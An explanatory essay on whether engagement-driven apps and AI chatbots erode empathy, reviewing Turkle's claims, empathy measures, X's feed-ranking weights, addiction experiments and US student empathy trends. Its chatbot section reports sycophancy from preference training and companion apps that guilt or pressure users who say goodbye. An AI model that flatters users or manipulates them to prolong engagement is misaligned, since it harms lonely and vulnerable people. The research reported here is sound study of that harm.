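# Can addictive app design and AI interaction erode empathy across a whole society?

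## What is the claim, and what does it mean by empathy?

In everyday use, empathy means sharing, understanding and caring about what other people feel. For more than a decade, some psychologists, sociologists and critics of the technology industry have argued that digital products erode it. The argument began with smartphones and social media, whose makers practise engagement optimisation, which means choosing what a product shows by how much it increases clicks, time spent or return visits. Critics call the design addictive when this leads people to use a product more than they want to. The argument now also covers conversational AI, both general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and AI companions such as Replika, which companies build for friendship, romance or emotional support. In its strong form, the argument is that so many people would lose so much empathy that people across whole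 societies would treat one another worse.

### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has pressed the case longest. Her 2015 book *Reclaiming Conversation* draws heavily on interviews. The students in Turkle's chapter *The Flight from Conversation* follow a "rule of three" at dinner: before looking down at a phone, check that at least three people at the table have their heads up. Talk carries on, but everyone keeps it light, since friends keep dropping in and out of it. Turkle thinks the habit reaches well beyond dinner. Texting lets people edit themselves and ration one another, so they avoid the unplanned conversation in which, on her account, they learn to attend to somebody else's feelings. Interviewed for MIT News' *3 Questions* when the book came out, she said outright that "phones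 diminish empathy", and cited a 40 percent fall in empathy among college students over twenty years. She added that five days at a phone-free camp were enough to bring it back. (She calls herself pro-conversation, not anti-technology.)

Turkle's new book, *Artificial Intimacy*, published on 29 September 2026, extends the case to chatbots. Its publisher presents it as a warning that reliance on human-like chatbots is eroding "our capacity for empathy". Cole (2026), in *How AI Chatbots Are 'Deskilling' Human Empathy*, calls this loss "deskilling". Turkle sees chatbots as a continuation of social media. In a Harvard Gazette interview, Laine Perfas's *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026), she called social media "the gateway drug to artificial intimacy" because it got people used to turning to a screen when they felt sad or bored.

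The other main proponent is the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation co-founded by Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. Harris argues that companies compete for attention because their advertising income depends on it, and he calls the combined damage to attention, relationships and civility "human downgrading". The Center's *Ledger of Harms* (2021) has a section headed "Less empathy, more confusion and misinterpretation". One of the section's eleven findings has empathy as an outcome. Another comes close, reporting that people who treat an assistant such as Siri as human later dehumanise actual humans. The rest cover topics such as distracted partners and the hours children spend on devices.

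The Center for Humane Technology published a fuller version of its claim in *What's at Stake* (2026). The essay begins with AI companies that put engagement ahead of users' wellbeing, then turns to products that stand in for friends and therapists. It lists "a breakdown in empathic capabilities" among the consequences already visible, and ends with weaker trust and a society more open to polarisation and exploitation. The essay asserts the breakdown but describes no measurement of it.

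The best-known sceptics have mostly argued about whether social media causes anxiety and depression in teenagers, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt claimed in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), rather than whether it erodes empathy. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists based in Britain, have argued from large surveys that the link between screen use and well-being is very small. *Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026), an openly partisan review from a McGill University lab, includes both among Haidt's critics. Candice Odgers, who has studied adolescent mental health for 25 years, writes in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026) that "the panic around teens' use of social media deviates from the science". *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) also describes the link as weak.

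Those objections apply only partly to empathy, because they concern anxiety, and a weak link with anxiety is little evidence about the size of any link with empathy. The psychologists Waytz and Gray address empathy more directly in *Does Online Technology Make Us More or Less Sociable?* They reviewed research on emotion recognition, empathy and perspective taking, and judged much of the evidence inconclusive. The two camps also overlap. Przybylski himself, with Netta Weinstein, ran the 2013 experiments in which strangers felt less close to each other when a phone was in view, and Turkle has relied on that finding ever since. Sara Konrath, the psychologist whose team produced the 40 percent figure, takes a milder view than Turkle. According to the John Templeton Foundation's account of her views, much depends on how people use digital tools and what those tools displace.

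### Five steps from an app to a society

To get from the design of a product to a worse society, five things have to be true:

1. Design lengthens use. People spend more time with the product than they would if its makers had not built it to hold them.
2. Use displaces or changes contact with people. The time, or the need for company, would otherwise have gone to someone else, or the contact that remains gets thinner.
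3. That lowers a person's empathy.
4. Enough people change, and norms change with them, to alter a society.
5. The change makes people behave worse towards one another.

If any of these five steps fails, the whole claim is weaker. If each step has an 80 percent chance of being true and the steps are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. In practice they are not fully independent, and some may not be necessary. For example, reading contemptuous posts all day might make someone less empathetic even if they see friends as often as before. So some versions of the claim could survive a failed step, but they would need to explain how empathy declines without it.

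The steps also need different kinds of evidence. Companies' own experiments can show whether a feature makes people use a product for longer. Time diaries can show whether people spend fewer hours with friends, though only an experiment can show that phones caused the fall. To show that a person's empathy has changed, researchers need to measure it before and after, which few do; loneliness, mood and a stated preference for chatbots are different outcomes. To show that a society has changed, they need surveys that repeat the same questions over decades, and even a well-documented national fall in empathy would not show the cause. The last step, which is easy to overlook, needs evidence about behaviour, because it would be hard to say what a society had lost if empathy scores dropped but people still gave blood and checked on elderly neighbours as often as before.

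### Three things called empathy

"Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says of empathy in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. The public doesn't agree either, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) reports. Davis and his co-authors attribute the confusion to using one name for different processes and different names for nearly the same process. They recommend that research claims name the specific process instead of using the word "empathy."

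Three parts of empathy matter here. Affective empathy, which Davis and colleagues call vicarious affect, is sharing another person's feeling. Perspective taking, the main part of cognitive empathy, is working out what another person thinks or feels. Empathic concern, or compassion, is caring about another person's welfare.

Affective empathy, perspective taking and concern usually occur together, so one word is enough in ordinary life, but each can occur without the others. For example, a woman on a plane is frightened when the engines change pitch. The man on her left becomes afraid too and turns up his music to get away from the feeling. That is affective empathy, and it doesn't help her. Across the aisle, an off-duty pilot understands exactly what frightened her, which is perspective taking, but he feels little and goes back to his crossword. The passenger on her right has never understood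 fear of flying and isn't afraid now, but feels concern for her and offers her a hand to hold. A technology that dulled the first man's response would lower his "empathy" and might make him more helpful to her.

A person can also have the ability to empathize without the willingness, or feel empathy without expressing it. A tired nurse may be able to read a patient's face but choose not to look. Someone who feels a friend's grief keenly may send only a two-word text, while a chatbot can write a beautiful letter for someone who feels little. Critics of AI do not always distinguish between ability, willingness and expression. Turkle's deskilling is a loss of ability. The education researcher Zak Stein, whose argument the Center for Humane Technology sets out in *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, worries most about people coming to prefer intimacy with machines, which is a matter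 of willingness. The difference matters because willingness can return quickly when circumstances change, whereas a child who never acquired a skill may have to learn it late. Turkle's five-day recovery, if it is real, fits inattention or lack of practice better than lasting damage.

### How researchers measure it

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, especially the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), which Mark Davis published in 1980. Respondents rate, on a five-point scale, how well each of 28 statements describes them. The perspective-taking statements cover habits such as listening to both sides of a quarrel or imagining oneself in the place of a person one is annoyed with. The empathic concern statements cover tender or protective feelings towards people who are worse off or being exploited. The other two scales cover becoming absorbed in fictional characters and becoming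 distressed in emergencies. None of the four scales is a pure measure of affective empathy.

The IRI is cheap, and researchers have given it to students for decades, which makes comparison over time possible. Its weakness is that people rate themselves. They may flatter themselves or not know how empathetic they are. They also judge themselves against those around them, so if a whole campus became colder, an average student might still tick "describes me well" for a statement about caring for others. Scores can also fall without any change in conduct if it becomes more acceptable to admit to indifference.

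Tests of reading emotion from faces do not rely on people rating themselves. In the best known, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people look at photographs of the eye region and choose which of four words fits. Scores depend partly on vocabulary, and still photographs leave out facial movement. The "right" answer is the one judges agreed on, since nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt. A person can also score very well without caring about others, as a swindler might.

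Empathic accuracy tasks resemble real life more closely. Two people talk on camera. One then watches the recording and notes what they were thinking at particular moments, and the other tries to guess those thoughts. Raters score how close the guesses are. The method is laborious, which keeps samples small, and the score depends partly on how easy the first person is to read.

The remaining approach is to watch whether people help, for instance by giving away some of their payment or staying behind to assist a stranger. This evidence is especially valuable because the fifth step is about behaviour. But a single act in a laboratory is an unreliable sign of someone's character, because people also help out of guilt or to look good, and a compassionate person in a hurry may walk past.

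These don't all seem to measure the same quantity, because their scores barely rise and fall together. The psychologists Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld pooled dozens of studies in 2019 and found that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in their scores on performance tests. Reviewers have also found that nearly half of published empathy studies used a measure that did not quite match the study's own definition of empathy.

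Turkle told MIT News that empathy had fallen by 40 percent "in all the ways we know how to measure" it. Her 2015 New York Times essay, *Stop Googling. Let's Talk*, explains that the figure comes from Konrath's review of 72 studies. Those studies used one instrument, the IRI, on which college students rated themselves. The camp study behind the five-day recovery found that preteens improved on a test of reading emotions in faces and on video. Turkle calls both of these empathy. Either result might be sound, but they do not show the same thing falling and then recovering.

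### How big, and what caused it

An effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, which makes results from different scales comparable. For example, light users of social media might average 3.60 on the perspective-taking scale, which runs from 1 to 5, and heavy users 3.48. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.60, meaning that roughly two-thirds of people score within 0.60 of their group's average, then d is 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 0.20. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.20, a randomly chosen light user will score higher than a randomly chosen heavy user about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

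Researchers who study hours of use without sorting people into groups often report a standardised β. A β of −0.10 means that someone one standard deviation above average in use scores, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation lower in empathy. The *Ledger of Harms* often describes findings as "significant", which means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference as large as the one found. With enough participants, even a trivial difference is significant.

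A correlation between heavy use and low empathy, whatever its size, could arise because use lowers empathy, because less empathic people like their phones more, or because something else, such as loneliness or a bad year at school, causes both. A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly, so it shows which came first. The Center for Humane Technology lists one that followed 11,000 people aged 20 to 97. In that study, social media use predicted anxiety a year later, and anxiety also predicted later use. Even if only use had predicted anxiety, an earlier third factor could have caused both.

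Only a randomised trial deals with that problem directly. Chance decides who changes their habits, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck, and a later gap too large to be luck is caused by the change. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to give up a product for a set time. In one month-long trial of over 1,600 American adults, those who left Facebook reported better emotional well-being and became less politically polarised, but neither is a measure of empathy. Such trials are strong evidence about individuals over weeks but much weaker evidence about norms, because a person who quits for a month still spends time with friends who haven't, and still grew up among people with phones.

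## How do apps and chatbots hold attention, and how much use is compulsive?

In a 1971 essay on designing organisations, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, and a day has the same number of hours however much there is to read. When information is nearly free, attention becomes scarce and someone will pay for it.

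Social networks give their service away and make money by selling adverts between posts. Suppose a network shows one advert for every ten posts and earns a cent from each advert. Someone who scrolls through 200 posts a day brings in 20 cents. If a redesign gets that person to scroll through 240, they bring in 24 cents, and with 100 million such users the company earns another $4 million a day at little extra cost. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), cites an estimate that over 5 billion people use social media, for more than two hours a day on average.

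### How a feed picks the next post

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The researchers in that article found that an earlier release was of little use. Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) that on 13 August 2026 the company added the weights it actually applies. Outsiders can now follow most of the calculation.

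*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one blogger's reading of X's code, describes how the app chooses which posts to show. When someone opens the app, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows, and a model retrieves others based on what the person has responded to before. A ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each post. Most are probabilities, such as the chance that this person will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score, which X describes as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. After some adjustments, including one that stops a prolific author from filling the screen, it sorts the posts by score, keeps the top 50 and shows about 35.

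A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The ranking multiplies each weight by the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, regardless of how many people already have. So some people were wrong to conclude, by dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would never affect the order of posts.

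Suppose a woman follows an account that posts a photograph of a kingfisher, while a stranger posts a sneering attack on people who do her job. If asked beforehand, she would choose the kingfisher. The table uses X's weights from August 2026 and hypothetical probabilities. The weight for tapping "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary by a user, Mick, on successive releases of the code.

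| Predicted action | Weight | Kingfisher photo | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% → 0.150 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 12% → 0.600 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% → 0.040 | 1% → 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% → −0.043 | 0.5% → −0.216 |
| Report | −234 | 0% → 0 | 0.02% → −0.047 |
| Score | | 0.197 | 0.557 |

X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 when the viewer does not follow its author, so the angry post drops to 0.42. That is still twice the score of the kingfisher photograph. This can happen without anyone at X choosing to promote anger. The viewer is far more likely to like the photograph, but a like adds little to the score, and she is more likely to reply to an insult than to a picture of a bird. The negative weights give her some protection. If the model put her chance of tapping "not interested" on the angry post at 1.2 percent instead of 0.5 percent,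 the two posts would score the same. But people may not think to tap that button while they are arguing.

The company keeps adjusting the weights. Mick reports that by December 2026 the weight on "not interested" had grown to −55.72 and the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, which would narrow the gap in this example without closing it. X has also built a label that removes the reply points from posts written to draw replies, though Mick could not confirm that it was live. With that label, the angry post's score would fall below zero, putting it at the bottom. So a feed ranked for engagement can match what its users want more or less closely, depending on which engagement the company counts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) re-ranked tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them, and the new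 feeds contained less anger than Twitter's own.

### What keeps a person scrolling

Ranking determines what a person sees next, and other features make them less likely to stop. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom, so the page never ends and offers no natural place to stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer chooses to leave. Notifications reach people who have already left. Unpredictable rewards work as they do on a slot machine. Most posts in a feed are dull, but the next one might be very funny or a message from an old friend, so there is always a reason to keep scrolling.

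It is much less clear how many minutes each feature adds. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, cite a review which concluded that unpredictable rewards, social validation and constantly renewed content all weaken people's control over their use. That argument describes mechanisms but gives no figure for any of them. Companies can measure the effects much more easily, for example by switching autoplay off for a random one percent of users and comparing them with the rest. They run such tests all the time but seldom publish the results. They still keep these features, which is a reason to think the features work, but it doesn't show how well.

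Even a published figure for the minutes a feature adds would not show whether the feature is addictive. As Allcott and colleagues explain, a feature can lengthen use because people enjoy it and would choose more of it, or because it tempts them into spending time they would have ruled out that morning. Only the second kind is addictive in the sense used here. The researchers ask for more work on telling the two apart.

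### How much of the time is against people's own wishes

The experiment behind that brief is the best attempt so far to measure compulsive use as a share of all use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, treat addiction as a combination of habit and poor self-control. In their model, a person's use in one period, *x*ₜ, adds to a stock of habit, *s*ₜ, which makes later use more attractive:

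*s*ₜ₊₁ = ρ(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ)

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the habit that carries over into the next period. The model represents self-control problems as temptation, measured by γ. Someone planning ahead values the use at *u*, but in the moment chooses as if it were worth *u* + γ*x*ₜ. If γ is zero, people do what they planned. The larger γ is, the more they exceed their plans, and people who underestimate their own γ will also underestimate their future use.

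In spring 2020, economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that didn't reveal the subject of the study. Each participant installed an app that recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than those who weren't paid, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less.

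To measure temptation, the researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Using it was optional, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average, these participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they had no trouble with self-control.

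The model's estimate of overuse is larger than 22 minutes because habit amplifies temptation. In a simplified version, people ignore habit when they decide, as these participants largely did, and each extra minute of regular use builds enough habit to add another 0.54 minutes. Those added minutes build habit too, so 22 minutes of temptation grows to 22 ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 48. The full model also gives 48 minutes a day, which is 31 percent of use.

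The average hides wide variation. Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones. The participants were volunteers at the start of a pandemic, and they set limits with guidance from the surveys, which probably made the tool work better than it would in a settings menu. On the other hand, the estimate rises when the economists reweight the sample to resemble the country, and short videos have become much more common since 2020.

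The 31 percent also doesn't measure how much use design causes. Design's share could be lower, because people in the same survey reported trouble with unhealthy food, exercise and saving for retirement, and even a phone that wasn't designed to hold attention would tempt someone who was putting off work. It could also be higher, because making a product more entertaining lengthens the use people plan as well as the use they regret.

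The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found a much smaller figure when they surveyed 380 American Instagram users. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18 percent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2 percent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, such as cravings, withdrawal or carrying on despite harm. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson adds that the true share of addicted users is probably lower still, because a clinician would not diagnose everyone at risk. Anderson and Wood suspect that the press has popularised the term "addiction". They found 4,383 American news articles over three years that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". The label may also do harm. In a second sample of 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction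 felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because 2 percent is a share of people and 31 percent is a share of minutes. Someone can spend 45 minutes longer on apps than they meant to every evening without ever having a craving. The thresholds also differ. In the 2020 experiment, 41 percent of participants often or always had at least one of the more severe signs on its addiction scale, whereas a clinical scale looks for a cluster of them. Both teams think habit plays a large part in heavy use, but they disagree about the term "addiction". Allcott and colleagues conclude that many people are addicted, by the economic definition, while Anderson and Wood want journalists and policymakers to use the term more selectively.

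For the argument about empathy, how long people spend on apps matters more than whether their use is compulsive. An evening on Instagram is an evening away from friends, whether or not the user intended it. Compulsion matters more to how easily people could cut back, and the experiment is fairly encouraging on that point, since modest payments and a simple tool both helped ordinary adults do so. The experiment did not measure empathy, and the closest it came was one item on its addiction scale about preferring the phone to human interaction.

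### How chatbots hold people

A chatbot's maker can shape every sentence a user sees because the chatbot generates each reply for that user, whereas a feed can only select from existing posts.

Developers shape a chatbot's behavior partly through training. They show people alternative answers, record which ones they prefer, and train the model to produce more of that kind. Because people often prefer agreement, this can lead to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm users more than is warranted. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that commercial pressure makes this worse, because companies gain from time spent, messages sent and return visits. They infer this from the incentives rather than from any company's records. Answers that please users also do not always keep them engaged, since a programmer who is delighted to get working code on the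 first try may then close the chat.

Chatbots that remember past conversations give people a reason to come back. A user whose chatbot has stored details of her divorce and the name of her dog can pick up where she left off, but with a rival product she would have to start over. This memory is useful to someone who is tired of explaining a chronic illness. Shi and colleagues think it also speeds up attachment, and they want regulators to cap how much a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations. Companion apps also give the chatbot a persona, with a name and a character. Character.ai offers millions of these personas, which its users create.

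People treat a chatbot persona with some courtesy, such as saying goodbye before they leave, which they don't do with a feed like Instagram. That goodbye gives the chatbot's maker a chance to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11 to 23 percent of conversations across three sets of chatbot records, and in more than half of the longest ones.

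De Freitas and colleagues then examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was going too soon, and in others it claimed that it existed only for the user. In a few, it described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, made no such appeals. The researchers took this as a sign that design intent matters. But an outside audit cannot show whether a company asked for these lines or its model picked them up from romantic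 fiction and role-play in its training data.

These appeals keep people talking, at least briefly. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a plain goodbye in return stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those told that the companion had one more thing to say before they left stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the plain goodbye, but by smaller margins. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the pushier ones. Enjoyment explained neither effect. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of users said again that they were leaving, many of them politely.

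These effects are large in relative terms, but the best tactic kept people chatting for 82 more seconds, in a single session with paid participants who were new to the chatbot. We can't infer from this how a lonely person would respond to the same plea every night for a year.

The evidence on compulsive chatbot use comes mostly from users' own reports. Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots every week, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on them. Existing scales of AI dependence did not identify these people. Anderson and Wood found a similar mismatch on Instagram and concluded that users were exaggerating. Milton and colleagues concluded instead that the scales were missing something, because the young adults used "dependence" to mean that they used AI constantly, handed tasks over to it and felt their own abilities declining. Each conclusion could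 be right for its own product, since a person can be unable to write an email without AI and still not crave it.

### What changes when users pay

Subscriptions weaken the link between time spent and revenue. A subscriber who sends ten messages a month pays the same as one who sends a thousand but costs less to serve, so the company earns more from the light user that month. But it also needs subscribers to renew. An assistant could encourage renewal by doing the job quickly. Subscribers to a companion chatbot are paying to continue a relationship, so the company can profit from their attachment even if it has no interest in long sessions.

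In practice, apps combine these business models. A free user who comes back every day is more likely to start paying, and apps that sell extras inside the conversation earn more when it goes on longer. De Freitas and colleagues note that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, and that every app except Flourish sold premium add-ons. Of the five apps that sold add-ons, PolyBuzz and Talkie held users back at the highest rates when users said goodbye, and Chai did so at the lowest. Replika had no adverts but held users back in nearly a third of farewells. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of how they make money from their other differences.

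Subscriptions could still discourage the cruder tactics. In another of the experiments, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. A company that depends on renewals loses more from this than one that has already earned advertising money from the extra minute of use.

### The law at the end of 2026

Governments and courts have begun to treat design itself as a possible harm. In 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the EU's Digital Services Act. In the United States, Allcott and colleagues report, a Los Angeles jury decided in March 2026 in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms, and awarded $6 million. It was the first social media addiction case to reach trial. Thousands more are waiting, and the verdict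 does not settle how they will go. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from showing algorithmically selected posts to under-18s without a parent's consent.

For chatbots, the main American law is California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to protect vulnerable users and to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Shi and colleagues call it a meaningful start but object that it does not clearly cover general-purpose assistants, which they think provide most emotional support from AI. They also object that it addresses what can go wrong within one conversation, while the change that worries them builds up over months. They would bar companies from using engagement metrics to steer emotionally supportive conversations and require chatbots to occasionally prompt users to take the same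 worry to a friend.

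## Has empathy fallen while these technologies spread?

If apps and chatbots weaken empathy across a society, average empathy scores should fall as more people use them. The best-known record is of American college students' scores on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), an empathy questionnaire. Average scores fell between 1979 and about 2008, then rose for a decade while smartphones spread to nearly everyone of college age.

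### The fall to 2009

Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing (2010), in *Changes in Dispositional Empathy in American College Students Over Time*, compiled this record from earlier studies using cross-temporal meta-analysis. They gathered 72 samples, totaling 13,737 students who had taken the IRI between 1979 and 2009. They then fitted a line through the samples' average scores by year, giving larger samples more weight. The students were about 20 years old throughout, so a falling line means that later students rated themselves lower than earlier ones had at the same age.

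Scores fell on two of the four scales. *Psycho kids today*, a linguist's 2012 critique on Language Log, quotes the researchers' estimates that empathic concern dropped from 4.06 in 1979 to 3.64 in 2009, and perspective taking from 3.66 to 3.36. The standard deviation within a typical sample was 0.65 points for concern and 0.68 for perspective taking, so the falls come to *d* = 0.65 and *d* = 0.44. A randomly chosen student from 1979 would outscore one from 2009 about 68 percent of the time on concern and 62 percent on perspective taking. Absorption in fictional characters and distress in emergencies showed no clear trend, so students had not just become warier of agreeing with emotional statements. Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing found the steepest falls in samples from after 2000.

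Most samples came from whichever colleges happened to run a study that year, often with undergraduates taking part for course credit. Nobody chose them to represent the country, and adding more students would not fix that. Based on the correlations quoted by Language Log, the year explains about 14 percent of the variation between samples in concern and 7 percent in perspective taking. The rest comes from other differences between the samples, and a few unusual ones late in the period could skew the trend. Konrath (2012) argues in *The Empathy Paradox* that the mix of students had not changed substantially over those years, but she accepts that the method cannot show whether 60-year-olds changed too.

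Data from a much larger group suggested otherwise. According to Live Science's *Today's College Students Lack Empathy*, more than 450,000 high-school seniors from different generations had answered a survey about themselves, and recent seniors were no more self-centred than their parents had been at that age. Self-centredness is not the same as low empathy, but O'Brien had told reporters that a growing emphasis on the self went with "a corresponding devaluation of others". If that emphasis did not grow, the explanation is much weaker.

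### Where "40 percent" comes from

In *Empathy*, the University of Michigan press release announcing the study, Konrath said that students were "about 40 percent lower in empathy" than students 20 or 30 years before. The figure describes a change in rank, though most readers would take it to mean that students had lost two-fifths of their empathy.

A student with average concern in 1979 ranked at the 50th percentile. The average student of 2009 would have ranked at about the 26th among the students of 1979, a drop of 48 percent. For perspective taking, the same calculation gives a drop from the 50th percentile to the 33rd, or 34 percent. The journalist Jeannine Stein (2010) reported both percentage drops in *College students may be lacking in empathy, study finds*, and their average is 41 percent.

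Stated this way, even a small change sounds large, since a *d* of 0.2 becomes a fall of 16 percent. The scores themselves fell by about 10 percent for concern and 8 percent for perspective taking, as Language Log points out. Those percentages are also a little arbitrary, because they depend on how researchers number the answers. If researchers number them from 0 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5, the same fall in concern becomes 14 percent.

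Standard deviations avoid the problem, and a drop of 0.65 standard deviations is still substantial. The psychologist Jamil Zaki summarized the change more fairly in Scientific American's *What, Me Care?*, writing that almost 75 percent of students rated themselves as less empathic than the average student of 30 years earlier. That figure is right for concern, the scale that fell most. For perspective taking, the share would be about two-thirds.

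### The recovery after 2008

When Sherry Turkle cited the 40 percent fall in 2015, scores had been rising for several years, but nobody had yet combined the newer samples. Konrath, Alison Jane Martingano, Fritz Breithaupt and Mark Davis later did so in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* (2024). They found that a straight line no longer fitted the scores. The trend was cubic, a curve that can bend twice, and both perspective taking and empathic concern had risen since 2009. An earlier conference abstract, *The Kids Are Alright* (Konrath, Davis and colleagues, 2022), put the turning point at 2008.

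Konrath's university said in a press release carried by NonProfit PRO that the new scores were almost back to the highs of the 1970s. If so, students regained most of the 0.65 standard deviations they had lost in concern and most of the 0.44 they had lost in perspective taking in about ten years. This estimate of the rise is rough because it relies on the word "almost" and on the end points of the earlier trend line.

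Perspective taking also rose among new college students in the American Freshman Survey, as did empathic concern among high-school seniors in Monitoring the Future. Both surveys use nationally representative samples, which largely addresses the concern that the results depend on which colleges happened to run a study. They still rely on self-ratings, but doubts about self-ratings apply equally to the fall and the recovery.

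Konrath and colleagues then checked whether the scores rose and fell with changes in economic conditions, people's relationships with one another, or broader views of the world. The Great Recession began just as the scores turned, but unemployment and similar measures did not account for the change. They favour a change in relationships as the explanation, as empathy was higher when loneliness was higher. Konrath suggests that young people who see loneliness around them may reach out, or that their own loneliness makes them want company more.

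Konrath had earlier proposed nearly the opposite. When the fall in empathy was in the news, Zaki reported that she pointed to growing social isolation, since more Americans were living alone and fewer were joining groups. He also cited experiments in which lonely people were more likely to cheat someone who trusted them. Isolation may harden some people while loneliness makes others more attentive. But with only one average a year, any two things that both rise for a decade will appear related, so the link between loneliness and empathy is weak evidence about cause. It is still a problem for the argument that phones reduce empathy by making people lonely. Even if phones did cause the loneliness of the 2010s, young people's ratings of their own empathy rose during that period.

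### Setting the scores beside the technologies

Konrath argued in 2012 that social media might have contributed to the fall, because the biggest drop coincided with its arrival. She cautioned that most of the research was correlational. The table shows the full empathy trend alongside the media of each period.

| Period | What spread in the United States | Students' perspective taking and concern |
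|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Television, from 10% of homes to 90% | No IRI yet |
| 1979–1999 | Cable television, video recorders, home computers, early internet | Falling slowly, if at all |
| 2000–2008 | Fast home internet, texting, the first big social networks | Falling fastest |
| 2009–2018 | Smartphones, feeds ranked for engagement | Rising |
| Since late 2022 | General-purpose chatbots and AI companions | No comparable series |

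No single technology fits the timing of the decline. The students who scored highest, in 1979, were born around 1959 and had grown up with a television in the house. Konrath notes that sets were on for six hours a day in American homes by 1960 and eight by the 1980s, so heavier viewing might have played some part. The decline from 2000 to 2008 fits the spread of the internet better. But Facebook did not open to the general public until 2006, and the first iPhone went on sale only in 2007, so very little of the decline can be due to smartphones, the devices Turkle blames most often.

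Students' empathy scores rose after 2008, which is evidence against a simple version of the claim. A 20-year-old student in 2018 was nine when the iPhone came out and had probably owned a smartphone through most of secondary school. If phones reduced empathy enough to change a society, that student's generation should have scored lower than the one before it, not higher.

Defenders of the claim have two reasonable replies. First, something else might have raised empathy enough to hide the damage, in which case scores would have risen further without phones. The trend can't rule that out or show that phones helped. Second, the damage might depend on age. College students in 2018 had learned to read faces before smartphones were common, whereas children born in 2012 had parents who were looking at their phones. Those children will start college around 2030, so the student data won't include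 people who grew up this way until then.

Turkle has not changed her mind. When CNN covered the update, in Lumer's *Empathy is on the rise in young people*, she said that "empathy happens best face to face". That may well be true, but average scores would not have to fall if young people still had enough face-to-face contact.

### Evidence of decline from elsewhere

The recovery appears in American data up to 2018. Researchers who used other questionnaires or studied other countries have reported declines, some over the same years.

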